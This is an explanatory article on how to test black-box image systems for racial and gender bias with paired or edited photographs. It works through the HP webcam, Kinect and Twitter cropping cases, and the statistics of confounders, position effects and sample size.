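# Testing image systems for bias by swapping and editing photographs

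## How a paired image test works when the model is hidden

A paired image test checks an image system for bias without looking inside it. The tester gives the system two pictures that differ in one respect, such as the skin tone or expression of the person in them, and compares the outputs. Journalists, researchers and ordinary users have run such tests on webcams, photo-cropping software, gender classifiers and AI models that answer questions about pictures. The test uses the same logic as matched-pair studies in which researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race.

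The method suits a black-box system, whose inputs and outputs a tester can see but whose internal workings are hidden. Most commercial image software is of this kind. In *Race and Computer Vision*, Monea supports the push for companies to open up their data and algorithms, but points out that such openness lies in the future and does not help anyone analyse the systems now in use. A tester can already use picture swaps to test a product bought from a shop.

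### The HP webcam

In December 2009 two co-workers, Desi Cryer, who is Black, and Wanda Zamen, who is white, posted a YouTube video of themselves trying out a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer. The software for its built-in webcam was meant to keep a user's face in the middle of the picture as the user moved. CNN's *HP looking into claim webcams can't see black people* (Simon, 2009) reported that the camera followed Zamen as she swayed in front of the screen but stayed still while Cryer moved about. "I think my blackness is interfering with the computer's ability to follow me," Cryer said. They made the video for laughs, without a script.

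Cryer and Zamen were in the same room, at the same angle and in the same light, as slfisher noted in *'Our Laptops Aren't Racist,' HP Says*, so the room or the camera alone could not explain the different results. But the two differed in sex as well as skin tone, and presumably also in height, hair, clothes and way of moving. The video therefore gave good reason to ask whether skin tone had made the difference, but it could not answer that question.

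In HP's reply, Tony Welch, who led the company's social media strategy for personal computers, wrote that the software used "standard algorithms" to measure contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and that the camera might have difficulty where there was too little foreground light. The Christian Science Monitor's *HP's 'racist' webcam* carried the same statement. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) write in *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist* that software of this type probably searches the picture for a pattern of dark and light blobs where the eyes, cheekbones and nose of a face would be. The search relies on contrast between the skin and the whites of the eyes, and dark skin makes it harder. Sandvig and colleagues inferred HP's method from the software's behaviour and from the published literature on face detection.

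Many viewers could easily see Cryer's face and wondered why a computer could not. One reason, according to TIME's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?*, is that a constant stream of images is usually too much for such software, so it discards detail before analysing them. The image on a tester's screen is therefore a poor guide to the image the software analysed.

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, then ran its own comparison. Simon reports that in standard lighting the webcam did not follow a Black man as it did a white man. When the testers added light sources, the camera tracked the Black man's face and movements.

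Both subjects were men, so a difference in sex could no longer explain the failure. When the testers kept the same man and changed only the light, the failure went away, so no fixed feature of his (skin, hair, height, face shape) was enough to cause it alone. The failure required weak light combined with either dark skin or some other difference between the two men.

People who accepted the lighting explanation tended to think it cleared the webcam of bias. Johnson (2009), in *HP's face-tracking webcams aren't 'racist'*, reports that the news site theGrio bought one of the webcams, found that it responded to staff "of all shades and colors", and suggested that lighting might explain why its result differed from Cryer's. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft Kinect "not racist"* (2010) quotes Carol Mangis, Consumer Reports' electronics blogger, describing the affair a year later as a rumour that the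 magazine had "debunked". "Debunked" is too strong, because in ordinary light the webcam worked for the white man but not for the Black man. Lighting explains how that gap arose and how to close it. Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009) described the findings more accurately, saying that the camera needs foreground light and that users with more pigment in their skin seem to have to sit closer.

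### What a difference in output shows

A paired test compares a system's outputs on two images meant to differ in only one feature. If the images do differ only in that feature, and the system always gives the same output for the same input, the tester can conclude that the feature changed the result for this picture whenever the outputs differ, without knowing anything about the code.

A little notation shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. Write f(skin, rest) for the output, where "rest" stands for everything in the picture other than skin tone. The tester wants to know

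f(light, rest) − f(dark, rest).

With photographs of two different people, the rest changes as well. Call it rest₁ in the picture of the light-skinned person and rest₂ in the other. What the tester then measures is

f(light, rest₁) − f(dark, rest₂) = [f(light, rest₁) − f(dark, rest₁)] + [f(dark, rest₁) − f(dark, rest₂)].

The left-hand bracket is the effect of skin tone, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of everything else. The tester sees only the total. A confounder is any feature that changes along with the one under test and could itself explain the result.

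In November 2010, Microsoft launched Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for its Xbox games console that could also log players in by their faces. GameSpot's *Kinect has problems recognizing dark-skinned users?* describes tests on the site's own staff in which clothing affected recognition. Kinect recognised the lighter-skinned employees on the first try. Of three dark-skinned employees, it recognised one after a single calibration, recognised another inconsistently and never recognised the third. When GameSpot tried again in different rooms and clothes, Kinect recognised the second and third employees. Then one of them changed from a light blue shirt into a black one, in the same room and light, and recognition failed again through several calibrations.

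The shirt swap is a tighter comparison than anything in the HP video because it used the same man each time. It does not rule out an effect of skin tone, because GameSpot gives no sign of having put the lighter-skinned staff in black shirts, and a black shirt may matter more below a dark face than below a pale one. It does show that comparing two people in different clothes provides only weak evidence on this device.

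In the HP video, the light was the same for both people, so it was a background condition that affected how much the difference between them mattered, rather than a confounder in the strict sense. Lighting becomes a confounder when it varies with the person, for instance when one portrait is taken in a studio and the other in a dim office. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's *Why Racial Bias is Prevalent in Facial Recognition Technology* notes that underexposure lowers image quality more for darker skin. A tester who photographs a darker-skinned person and a lighter-skinned person under the same weak lamp will therefore get pictures of unequal quality, and would have to light the two differently to make the quality equal.

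The right control depends on the question. Someone buying a webcam wants to know whether it works in their own living room, so testing under the same lamp is fair. Someone who wants to know whether the software responds to skin tone itself, apart from poor image quality, needs equally good pictures. Sandvig and colleagues say that, because of differences in light, the same skin-detecting algorithm installed in Finland and in Singapore might have racist effects in only one of the two places.

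Changing one thing about one person helps show what a hidden model responds to. TIME describes how Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant, found that her family's Nikon camera kept flashing "Did someone blink?" after taking portraits in which nobody had blinked. When her brother posed with his eyes open unusually wide, the messages stopped. His skin, hair and features had not changed, so how far his eyes were open very likely triggered the warning. Testing whether the warning appears more often for Asian users than for others requires pictures of other people.

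With stored photographs, a tester can also edit the picture. A counterfactual image is an edited or generated version of a picture that shows how it would look if one feature were different, such as the same portrait with darker skin. Pose, clothes and background can stay exactly the same, which is impossible with photographs of two different people. But darkening the skin also lowers the average brightness of the whole picture and changes the contrast between the face and the background. Editing tools can also leave a blur or a seam, and a system may react to that. Skin tone, the measured lightness or colour of skin in an image, is also only one of the cues viewers use to assign a person to a racial group. Others include facial features, hair, dress and context. Even a flawless edit of the skin would therefore test only the effect of skin tone, and a conclusion about race would need further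 argument.

### Showing the pictures in both orders

Some systems take two pictures at once and pick one. This adds another confounder, because one picture has to go first, on top or on the left. A position effect is a system's tendency to favour an image because of where or when it appears, regardless of what it shows. If a tester puts picture A first and the system picks it, the reason may be the picture or its position, and the tester can't tell which from that run alone.

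The remedy is to run the pair again with the positions swapped, as Twitter users did in September 2020 with portraits of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input and never declares a tie, the two runs together have four possible results.

| A in first place | A in second place | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | A wins | Something in the pictures favours A, strongly enough to outweigh any position effect |
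| B wins | B wins | Something in the pictures favours B, strongly enough to outweigh any position effect |
| A wins | B wins | The first place wins both times: position decided the result |
| B wins | A wins | The second place wins both times: position decided the result |

A result in either of the two lower rows means that position was the stronger influence on this pair, but the system may still favour one picture. Suppose A has a lead of c over B because of what the pictures show, and the picture placed first gets a bonus of p. A's total lead is then c + p when it is first and c − p when it is second. If c = 0.03 and p = 0.05, A leads by 0.08 in one order and trails by 0.02 in the other, so the first picture wins both times even though the system leans towards A.

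If the system reports the totals, the tester can separate the content effect from the position effect. The content effect is half the sum of the two leads, (0.08 − 0.02)/2 = 0.03, and the position effect is half their difference, (0.08 + 0.02)/2 = 0.05. This works only if the two effects simply add, which the tester of a hidden model has to assume or check on other pairs.

If the model picks picture A in both orders, position doesn't explain the choice, but any other difference between the two pictures still could.

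### Repeated pairs and new pairs

Testers who get a striking result often run the same pair many times and report that it came out the same way every time. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, these repeats add no evidence of a general bias.

Testing new pairs adds evidence that rerunning the same pair does not. If a system has no bias by skin tone, and chance differences in framing and background decide which face wins, the light-skinned face has an even chance of winning any one pair, so a single win is unremarkable. The chance that it wins all of ten unrelated pairs is 1 in 1,024. The chance that it wins all ten runs of one pair is still one in two, because the same framing and background decide every run.

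Variety helps because accidental differences between the images affect the results in different directions and tend to cancel out, while a consistent difference does not. If every light-skinned face comes from a professional portrait and every dark-skinned face from a phone snapshot, a thousand pairs will give strong evidence of a difference between the groups, but the photography may be the cause.

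Repeating a test is more useful with a live camera, or with a system whose answers are partly random, than with a system that always gives the same answer to the same image. In front of a live camera, the sitter shifts and the light changes between runs, so repeats show how stable the result is for that sitter. GameSpot reported that Kinect failed on one employee through four calibration attempts, which makes a momentary glitch less likely, but the result still mostly applies to that employee, in that shirt and room.

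### Crossing two features

When a tester suspects a confounder and can control it, it is usually best to vary it along with the feature being tested and try every combination, which is called a crossed design. Consumer Reports used one on Kinect, testing two players of different skin tones at several light levels. TechCentral.ie reported that Kinect recognised both players in typical living-room light at night and failed on both when the testers turned the lights down further. It did not recognise one player and miss the other at any level. This is decent evidence that light, not skin tone, decided the outcome for those two players. It doesn't show what decided the outcome for GameSpot's staff. One dark-skinned staff member there had no trouble at all, and Consumer Reports' darker-skinned player may have been a similar case.

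The HP test was a crossed design with one combination missing. The published result covers the white man in standard light and the Black man in both standard and added light, but not the white man in added light. That combination matters because TIME suggested that a fair-skinned person under too much light might have had the same problem.

Suppose a system scores portraits between 0 and 1, and a tester has four versions of one portrait, covering every combination of light or dark skin and a neutral or smiling face.

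| | Neutral | Smiling | Gain from smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Dark skin | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Gap between light and dark | 0.07 | 0.01 | |

The light-skinned smiling picture and the dark-skinned neutral one differ in both skin and expression, so a tester who had only those two couldn't tell how much of the 0.15 gap between them was due to skin. The gap falls to 0.07 when both faces are neutral and to 0.01 when both are smiling.

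How much of the 0.15 is due to skin depends on which change is made first. Starting from the dark neutral picture, if the skin is lightened first, that accounts for 0.07 and adding the smile accounts for 0.08. If the smile is added first, it accounts for 0.14 and lightening the skin for 0.01. The order matters because the effect of skin in this example depends on the expression, which statisticians call an interaction. Averaging over the two expressions would give a skin gap of 0.04, which is too low for the neutral faces and too high for the smiling ones. The HP webcam showed a similar pattern with lighting instead of expression, with a large gap under one condition and little or none under the other.

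### Scores and decisions

The tester in the invented example had scores, but many systems report only a decision. The HP webcam moved or stayed still, and Kinect logged a player in or did not. Such systems usually decide by comparing a score with a cut-off, neither of which the tester can see.

Seeing only the decisions can hide a difference in scores or make a small one look serious. With a cut-off of 0.50, all four portraits in the invented example pass, so a tester would find no difference by skin tone, although the scores for the neutral faces are 0.07 apart. At 0.60, only the dark neutral portrait fails. At 0.695, the light smiling portrait passes and the dark smiling one fails, although their scores differ by only 0.01. The tester could not tell that this failure reflects a smaller difference than the one at 0.60.

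Systems that pick one picture out of two also hide the size of the difference, because they name a winner without showing whether it won narrowly or easily. Scores do show a difference, but their units mean little on their own. Whether 0.07 is a lot depends on how much the system's scores for ordinary portraits tend to vary. For the person in the picture, the decision may be the only thing that matters. They can be refused the service over a gap of 0.01 if it moves them across the cut-off, and a gap of any size makes no difference to them if it doesn't.

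A tester who sees only a system's decisions can still estimate something like a score by varying another condition until the decision flips. For the HP webcam, the tester could vary distance from the camera. If the webcam stops tracking one user at arm's length and another only from across the room, the two distances measure a difference that the yes-or-no output doesn't show. Consumerist's remark that darker-skinned users seem to have to sit closer is a rough measurement of this kind. For Kinect, the tester could vary the light, but only in small enough steps, because two players who both pass at one level and both fail at the next may still have different limits in between.

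## The Obama and McConnell photographs on Twitter, September 2020

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, complained on Twitter about the video-calling software Zoom. When a Black colleague turned on a virtual background, Zoom removed the colleague's head along with the room. Blavity's *Twitter and Zoom slammed for racist algorithms* quotes the complaint, in which Madland accused Zoom of mistaking "a nice pale globe in the background" for a better face.

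Madland illustrated the complaint with screenshots of the two men side by side. Twitter's mobile app previewed only part of each wide picture, and that part showed Madland but not the colleague. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Madland then posted the same picture flipped, so that the men changed sides. The preview showed Madland again.

According to Hackaday's *Community Testing Suggests Bias in Twitter’s Cropping Algorithm* (2020), both faces were visible in the screenshot, so a missing head could not explain why the colleague was cropped out. Flipping the screenshot controlled for position but not for other differences between the two men and their webcams. Dantley Davis, Twitter's chief design officer, suggested facial hair as one such difference, according to Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020). Another user in the thread tried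 photographs of a Black man and a white man, and Know Your Meme's *Twitter image thumbnail racial bias controversy* reports that the crop favored the white man in three of four attempts. Even if each attempt used a new pair, an unbiased cropper would favor the white man at least three times out of four with a probability of 5 in 16.

The next day the programmer Tony Arcieri posted two pictures designed to force a choice between two faces. Each was a tall strip with photographs of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader of the US Senate, at opposite ends and white space between them. Obama was on top in one strip and McConnell in the other. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane report in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* that each strip was 583 pixels wide and 3,000 high. Obama's photograph was 838 pixels high and McConnell's was 936, which left a white gap of 1,226 pixels.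 Even a square preview of the full width would be only 583 pixels high, so no preview could show both faces.

Twitter showed McConnell both times. By the time PetaPixel published *Twitter's Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020), users had retweeted Arcieri's post over 76,000 times and liked it over 190,000 times.

### How the cropper chose a face

During the weekend of the tests, the Twitter engineer Zehan Wang confirmed that the cropper used no face detection, as MyJoyOnline's *Twitter looking into racial bias in tweet image previews* reports. The crops were therefore not caused by a face detector missing the darker face, as the HP webcam case might suggest. Twitter's *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*, published in January 2018, explains that the company used to centre previews on the most prominent face it could detect. It stopped because many pictures contain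 no face and because the detector often missed faces or found them where there were none.

The replacement was a model that predicts saliency, which is how strongly a point in an image draws the human eye. Its training data come from eye trackers, which record where people look when they view pictures freely. People tend to look at faces, text, animals, other objects and areas of high contrast. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* adds that the viewers in such studies are often college students.

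Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, set out the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The software divides the picture into a grid, and the model gives each grid point a saliency score.
2. The software finds the single point with the highest score.
3. If the scores on the left and right halves of the picture are nearly symmetrical, the software ignores that point and crops to the centre.
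4. Otherwise it trims either the height or the width to fit the preview, and places the crop so that the highest point falls inside it, as close to the middle as the edges of the picture allow.

If the highest score on McConnell's face were 0.82 and the highest on Obama's were 0.81, the preview would show McConnell and none of Obama, just as it would if Obama's score were 0.10. Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, call this distortion "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. They report that the scores of different people in one picture usually differ only slightly. In a group photograph of AI researchers, for example, a crop around the second-highest-scoring point would have shown the top of the picture instead of the bottom.

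One remedy they suggest is to choose at random among the highest-scoring points. If the chances were proportional to the two scores above, Obama would appear in 49.7% of previews. Under Twitter's rule he appeared in none, and everyone who uploaded the same picture got the same crop. Even an exact tie would give the same crop each time if the software broke ties in a fixed way. The users who reposted Arcieri's strips and got McConnell again were therefore repeating the same calculation.

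The crop depends only on the highest-scoring point in the image, so one small detail can decide which face it shows. Yee and colleagues found that this point sometimes fell on a person's eye. Much of the argument that weekend was about which detail had caused the crop to show McConnell.

### Testing the rival explanations

Arcieri's post already reversed the two men's positions, but *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) quotes a user who saw another possible explanation. Twitter might simply show the top of the first picture in a post and the bottom of the last. If McConnell occupied both places, he would appear twice whatever the photographs looked like. The user proposed putting Obama there instead. PetaPixel reports that people reversed the order of the attached pictures and of the names in the tweet, and that neither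 change helped Obama, so position did not explain the result.

McConnell was wearing a red tie and Obama a blue one, so some users suggested that the cropper favoured red. Arcieri swapped the colours, and the cropper still chose McConnell. The test was well controlled because it changed only the ties in the same two portraits. It shows that McConnell did not need the red tie to be chosen, but the tie may still have helped. Suppose his score was 0.03 higher than Obama's, and a red tie added 0.01 to the wearer's score. Swapping the ties would have cut his lead to 0.01, and the preview would still have shown him.

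McConnell's red tie was a plausible explanation for why Twitter's crop favored him. When Prabhu and colleagues ran the same picture through Apple's saliency model, the highest-scoring point was on the tie. Google's cropping software, given the same picture and preview shape, picked Obama. The three companies' systems differed on the most eye-catching spot, so Twitter's crop to McConnell depended on the particular model as well as on the photographs.

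Arcieri then inverted the colours, as in a photographic negative, and this time the preview showed Obama. Inversion changes every pixel, so this result does not by itself confirm that the cropper favoured the lighter face, as many people concluded. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, inversion replaces each value v with 255 − v. If pale skin has a value of 200 and the wall behind it 250, the wall's value is 1.25 times the skin's. After inversion the values are 55 and 5, so the skin's value is 11 times the wall's. Inversion also turns dark suits white, teeth dark, and the white gap between the photographs black. The model had presumably seen few negatives of faces in training, so its scores for them may be a poor guide to its scores for ordinary portraits.

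Inverting the colours does not change shapes or sizes. In both versions, McConnell's photograph was about 12% taller than Obama's, and his pose and the curve of his mouth were the same. Since he lost in one version, those features were not enough to make him win regardless of colour and brightness. Skin tone remained a possible cause, as did the clothes, teeth, eyes and backgrounds.

Jack Philipson, another user, added more Obamas to the picture and removed the white space, and the cropper still chose McConnell. This adds little to the original result, although it looked more damning, because the cropper used the highest-scoring point in the picture and did not add up the scores of all the Obamas. If the best point in a photograph scores 0.81, the best score among ten copies is still 0.81, apart from any shift caused by the new surroundings.

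Removing the large white gap was more informative, because the model's scores for a face can depend on what else is in the picture, and the gap might have favoured one portrait. McConnell still won without it, which makes that unlikely, though the backgrounds inside the two portraits still differed. Philipson changed the number of Obamas and the gap together, so if the winner had changed, it would have been hard to tell why. The two changes could also, in principle, have cancelled each other out.

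### The smile

PetaPixel reports that the outcome reversed every time Kim Sherrell replaced the photograph of Obama with one in which he had a more obvious, high-contrast smile. Höppner (2020), in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, names McConnell's wide smile in the original photograph as a possible reason Twitter's crop showed him. Expression was thus a confounder in the original pair, because the two men differed in how they smiled as well as in skin tone.

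Sherrell's result shows that Obama's skin tone did not guarantee that he would lose to that photograph of McConnell, but skin tone could still have had an effect. If lighter skin raised the score by 0.03 and a brighter smile raised it by 0.05, the smile would outweigh the effect of skin tone. The result also doesn't establish that the smile made the difference, since a new photograph can also differ in lighting, background and head angle.

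Separating the effect of skin tone from that of expression would require testing every combination of the two. Some users tried different mixtures of smiling and unsmiling faces. According to WeRepSTEM's *What’s going on with Twitter’s image cropping algorithm* (2020), the cropper chose a smiling Black man over an unsmiling white man in some tests. In others, with several smiling and unsmiling faces, it consistently picked either a more masculine-looking face or the person with the lightest skin. These results suggest that expression mattered but was not the only factor. The pictures differed in too many other ways to determine how much it mattered.

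Several people suggested contrast as the underlying cause. One user in Li and colleagues' collection thought the software favoured light skin because facial features stand out more against it. Yee and colleagues considered a similar idea, that dark eyes contrast more strongly with light skin, but called it speculative. If it is right, skin tone affects the score through contrast, and a cropper that works this way still disadvantages darker-skinned people. Yee and colleagues write that explanations based on contrast do not excuse unequal results. Contrast between a face and the wall behind it is different because a photographer can change the wall. Davis also said that the brightness of the background sometimes affected the crop, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

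Contrast could also explain Sherrell's result. White teeth stand out more against darker skin, so a broad smile could help a dark-skinned face more than a light-skinned one.

Masters of Media describes a test that used two photographs of the same person, Michael Jackson. The cropper picked the one in which his skin was lighter. Another user then had an automated account warp the picture until the faces were no longer recognisable, and the preview still showed the area where the lighter face had been. This is some evidence that brightness or contrast affected the crop, at least in that picture, because a recognisable smile is very unlikely to have survived the warping. But the two photographs were separate portraits, so they differed in more than skin tone.

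A user quoted in Li and colleagues' study proposed a better experiment: darken McConnell's face, lighten Obama's, and pair each original photograph with its edited version. This would keep the smile and glasses the same within each pair, leaving skin colour as the main difference, along with any marks from the editing.

### Pairs that went the other way

Deutsche Welle tried two new pairs: the Black German footballer Jérôme Boateng with his white teammate Bastian Schweinsteiger, and Will Smith with Tom Cruise. Höppner reports that Twitter's preview hid the white man in both. Other users who tried new images got mixed results.

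These tests refute the claim that the cropper always picked the white face, but they are weak evidence of whether it did so more often than not. If the cropper had no bias and chance differences between photographs decided each pair, it would pick the Black man in both pairs 25% of the time. If it picked the white face in 60% of pairs, it would still pick the Black man in both 16% of the time. The cropper's choice of McConnell is equally weak evidence of bias, since it had a 50% chance under the first assumption and a 60% chance under the second. Deutsche Welle's pairs also didn't control for expression, clothes or lighting, which is a common problem with celebrity photographs.

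Mixed results are to be expected from a system this sensitive. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing the shape of the pictures, the lighting or the background brightness could greatly change how often the crop kept people from each group. They warned that this made it easy to produce figures to suit any story. Someone looking for a pair of photographs to prove a point in either direction would probably have found one quickly.

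### Which results people saw

Most people did not run their own tests. They saw tests that others had posted and shared, and striking results were more likely to be both posted and shared.

Suppose 1,000 users each try one new pair on a cropper with no bias. About 500 get the white face and 500 the Black face. If half of the first group post their result but only one in twenty of the second group do, the public sees 250 posts showing the white face and 25 showing the Black face. A reader who counted every post would conclude that the cropper picked the white face 91% of the time. Users who try several pairs and post only the most interesting result skew the count further. On the same unbiased cropper, someone who tries five pairs has a 97% chance of getting the white face at least once.

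These posting rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to determine. Li and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets about the case, but the collection leaves out anything people tried and did not post. Attention was uneven. The collected tweets received about 695,000 likes in total, while Arcieri's post alone had more than 190,000 when PetaPixel wrote about it.

Selection also affected Madland's discovery. Users were uploading millions of pictures to Twitter every day, and even an unbiased cropper would have cut a Black person out of many of them. Shen and colleagues point out that Madland was already thinking about racial bias in Zoom, which may have made the crop easier to notice. The crop was a good reason to form a hypothesis, but it cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

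Once the story was well known, people could also have an incentive to post crops that favored a Black man over a white man, because that result had become news. Yee and colleagues did later measure a modest preference for white faces over Black ones, as people had suspected. But readers could not have estimated its size from the examples in their feeds, however many they saw.

### What crowds do well and badly as testers

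Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases in which users detect and investigate harmful behaviour in software through ordinary use. They gathered 15 such cases and studied four closely, including this one. Madland was not testing Twitter when the crop first appeared. They think users are good at finding faults that formal tests miss, because users encounter situations the developers did not foresee.

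Crowds also produce rival explanations quickly. Besides running the tests on Obama and McConnell, users varied the background, the image contrast and the number of people, and they tried stock-photo models, cartoon characters and dogs. These tests took almost no effort because anyone with a Twitter account could query the system and publish the result in a single step, whereas testing the HP webcam required having the webcam. People with relevant knowledge could also join in, as Wang did on face detection.

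Users are much worse at combining their findings. Li and colleagues used a text classifier that was 88% accurate to sort the tweets by role. About 69% were emotional reactions, 10% offered evidence and 6% offered hypotheses. Those tweets came from 10,160 people, of whom only about 6% posted more than once, and were spread across 883 conversations. Two people could run the same test without knowing of each other, and a newcomer had no single place to see which ideas had already failed. Shen and colleagues suggest that some participants act as a "synthesizer", collecting results for others to build on.

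Li and colleagues argue that short, angry tweets made the problem visible and helped prompt the company to respond. But the attention a fault gets depends on more than how serious it is. In January 2019 a user had pointed out that the same cropper cut off the heads of two women in a news picture and left two men's heads intact. Shen and colleagues report that few people joined in and the complaint had little effect.

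How well a crowd finds faults also depends on the kind of fault. Shen and colleagues distinguish harms that a single instance can establish from those that require a comparison. When Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, one example was enough, because the software should never do that. A cropper with room for only one of two faces has to leave one out, so showing bias takes a pattern across many pictures. Li and colleagues write that a clear pattern emerges from multiple examples, but that is true only if people report their examples whatever the outcome, and Twitter gave them no reason to. One user did start a scripted test on 92 pairs, which at least fixed the set of pictures in advance.

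### Twitter's first response

On 20 September Liz Kelley, a Twitter spokesperson, thanked the people who had raised the issue. PetaPixel quotes her as saying that the company had tested for bias before releasing the model and found no evidence of it, "but it's clear that we've got more analysis to do". She promised to publish the work so that others could repeat it. Gizmodo Australia (2020) reports that she also cited Davis's post about other possible factors and an outside analysis that found a slight preference for Black faces. Davis wrote more bluntly in Madland's thread that "it's 100 percent our fault".

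Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, published on 1 October 2020, describes the company's earlier test. Staff had compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and men with women. In each of 200 trials per comparison, they joined two faces in one picture, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest saliency score. The company said its analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias, but admitted that it should have published the method when it launched the cropper.

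This design was better than the users' tests because it used many trials and did not depend on who chose to post. It was still rather small, though. If the trials were independent, a result based on 200 of them has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, and a cropper that picked white faces 55% of the time would pass the test about seven times in ten. Twitter's finding was therefore good evidence against a very large bias on the faces it tested, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The post also gave no details of the faces' expressions, lighting or backgrounds, which users had been arguing about.

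Twitter planned changes before it had a firmer answer. It said it would rely less on automatic cropping and give people more control over how their pictures appeared, so that a photograph would look the same to readers as it did to the person writing the tweet.

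## Three larger measurements of photo-cropping software

Three studies went beyond single pairs of celebrities and counted how often a cropper kept each kind of face. With Twitter's cropper, one found a slight preference for Black faces, another a small preference for white faces, and the third a large preference for white faces. Since all three tested this cropper, most of the disagreement must come from chance, the photographs, or how the researchers joined them.

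### Prabhu's 92 pairs

Vinay Prabhu, who studies algorithmic bias, began the scripted test on 92 pairs of faces during the weekend of the Obama and McConnell tweets. The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, a research set of standardised portraits whose subjects stated their own race and gender. The portraits have similar lighting, clothing and expression, so a red tie or a broad smile could not decide the result. Gizmodo (2020) reports that Prabhu posted the pairs on Twitter itself and that the preview showed the Black face in 52 of the 92.

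Ninety-two pairs are too few to tell whether the cropper slightly favoured darker skin, as Gizmodo concluded. A cropper with no preference would show the Black face 46 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(92 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.8. The count would differ from 46 by six or more about a quarter of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.25). The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of showing the Black face runs from roughly 46% to 66%, so the data fit anything from a small preference for white faces to a large one for Black faces.

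Twitter later measured an overall rate of 54% for white faces, which is at the edge of that range. A cropper with that rate would show 52 or more Black faces in about 3% of such tests. Prabhu's result is therefore weak evidence against a white preference of that size on these portraits.

Prabhu's test was also much too small to detect a preference of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 54% at the usual 5% threshold, a tester needs about

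((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46)) / 0.04)² ≈ 1,200 pairs.

With 92 pairs, the chance is about one in nine. A test of that size reliably detects only a strong preference, of around 65% or more.

VentureBeat quotes Prabhu as fearing that further testing would encourage people who were "appropriating the 40:52 ratio as proof of the fact that it's not racist", and he was reconsidering whether to go on. He was right that the ratio isn't proof, because a result that fits a white rate of anything from 34% to 54% can't rule out bias. But stopping for that reason would also have been a mistake. If testers drop a study when early results seem to help the wrong side, the published studies become as lopsided as the tweets were. Prabhu did later run a much larger test, with two colleagues.

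### Twitter's 10,000 pairs per comparison

Twitter's own researchers, Yee and colleagues, published their study in May 2021. They used photographs of people with Wikipedia pages and took each person's gender and ethnic group from Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia. After dropping the smaller groups, they had 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair of groups.

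Their measure was demographic parity, which here means that each of the two groups wins half the time. They reported how far the actual share was from 50%. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main gaps:

| Comparison | Favoured group | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 points |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 points |
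| White and Black women | White women | 7 points |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 points |

A distance of 4 points means that white faces won 54% of the time and Black faces 46%. The largest gap was between white women and Black men, with white women winning 63.5% of the time. WIRED's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021) adds that white women beat white men 62% of the time. The cropper's bias toward women was about twice as large as its bias toward white faces, although the public argument had been mostly about race.

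Yee and colleagues give the 63.5% figure a margin of error of one point either way. This margin accounts only for chance in drawing pairs from the photographs they had. The comparison used 213 white women, so each of their photographs appeared about 47 times in the 10,000 pairs. An unusually bright background could make the software select the same photograph dozens of times. Drawing a million pairs would shrink the margin to a tenth of a point, even with no new people in the sample.

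A rough calculation shows how much the choice of photographs could matter. Suppose each photograph has a fixed score, the higher score always wins, and the photographs are a random sample from a much larger stock. With m photographs of one group and n of the other, and no real preference between the groups, the standard error of the winning share is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

For 606 white men and 1,348 Black men this is 1.4 points, which gives a margin of nearly 3 points either way. The measured gap among men was only 2 points, so it could be due to chance in which photographs were in the collection. The gap between white and Black women was 7 points, which is larger than the margin of about 4.5 points. The evidence of a racial preference is therefore much stronger for women than for men.

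Random sampling would not remove a consistent difference between the groups' photographs. The supplement by Prabhu and colleagues shows how Twitter's researchers grouped ethnicities by race. They counted African Americans and Yoruba people as Black, and combined ten categories into the white group, including Ukrainians, Serbs, Greeks and Armenians. Photographs of people from such different places may differ in lighting, occasion, age and camera. The study did not match the photographs on any of these.

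Yee and colleagues checked one possible artefact. When two photographs had different heights, the software filled the gap with black, which might have helped lighter faces stand out. The results hardly changed when they scaled all photographs to the same height, so the black filling was probably not the cause.

### Why the preference among men reversed

In another variant, Yee and colleagues ran the model on each photograph alone, then compared the scores for every possible pair. The preference for white faces shrank among women and became a preference for Black faces among men. The preference for women over men stayed much the same.

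The photographs were identical in both versions of the test, so the reversal must come from joining them. A face's score depends partly on what else is in the picture, so adding a second face and background can change it. Suppose a Black man's photograph scores 0.80 alone and a white man's scores 0.78. If joining them lowers the first score to 0.76 and raises the second to 0.79, the white man's score is now higher. Scores from separate pictures may also be a poor basis for comparison. If the model in effect divides a limited amount of attention over each picture, a face gets a high score when little else in the picture draws attention.

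The joined version mattered for Twitter's users because the cropper chose between two people only when both were in one picture. But the reversal makes it hard to say that the model simply rates white men's faces higher.

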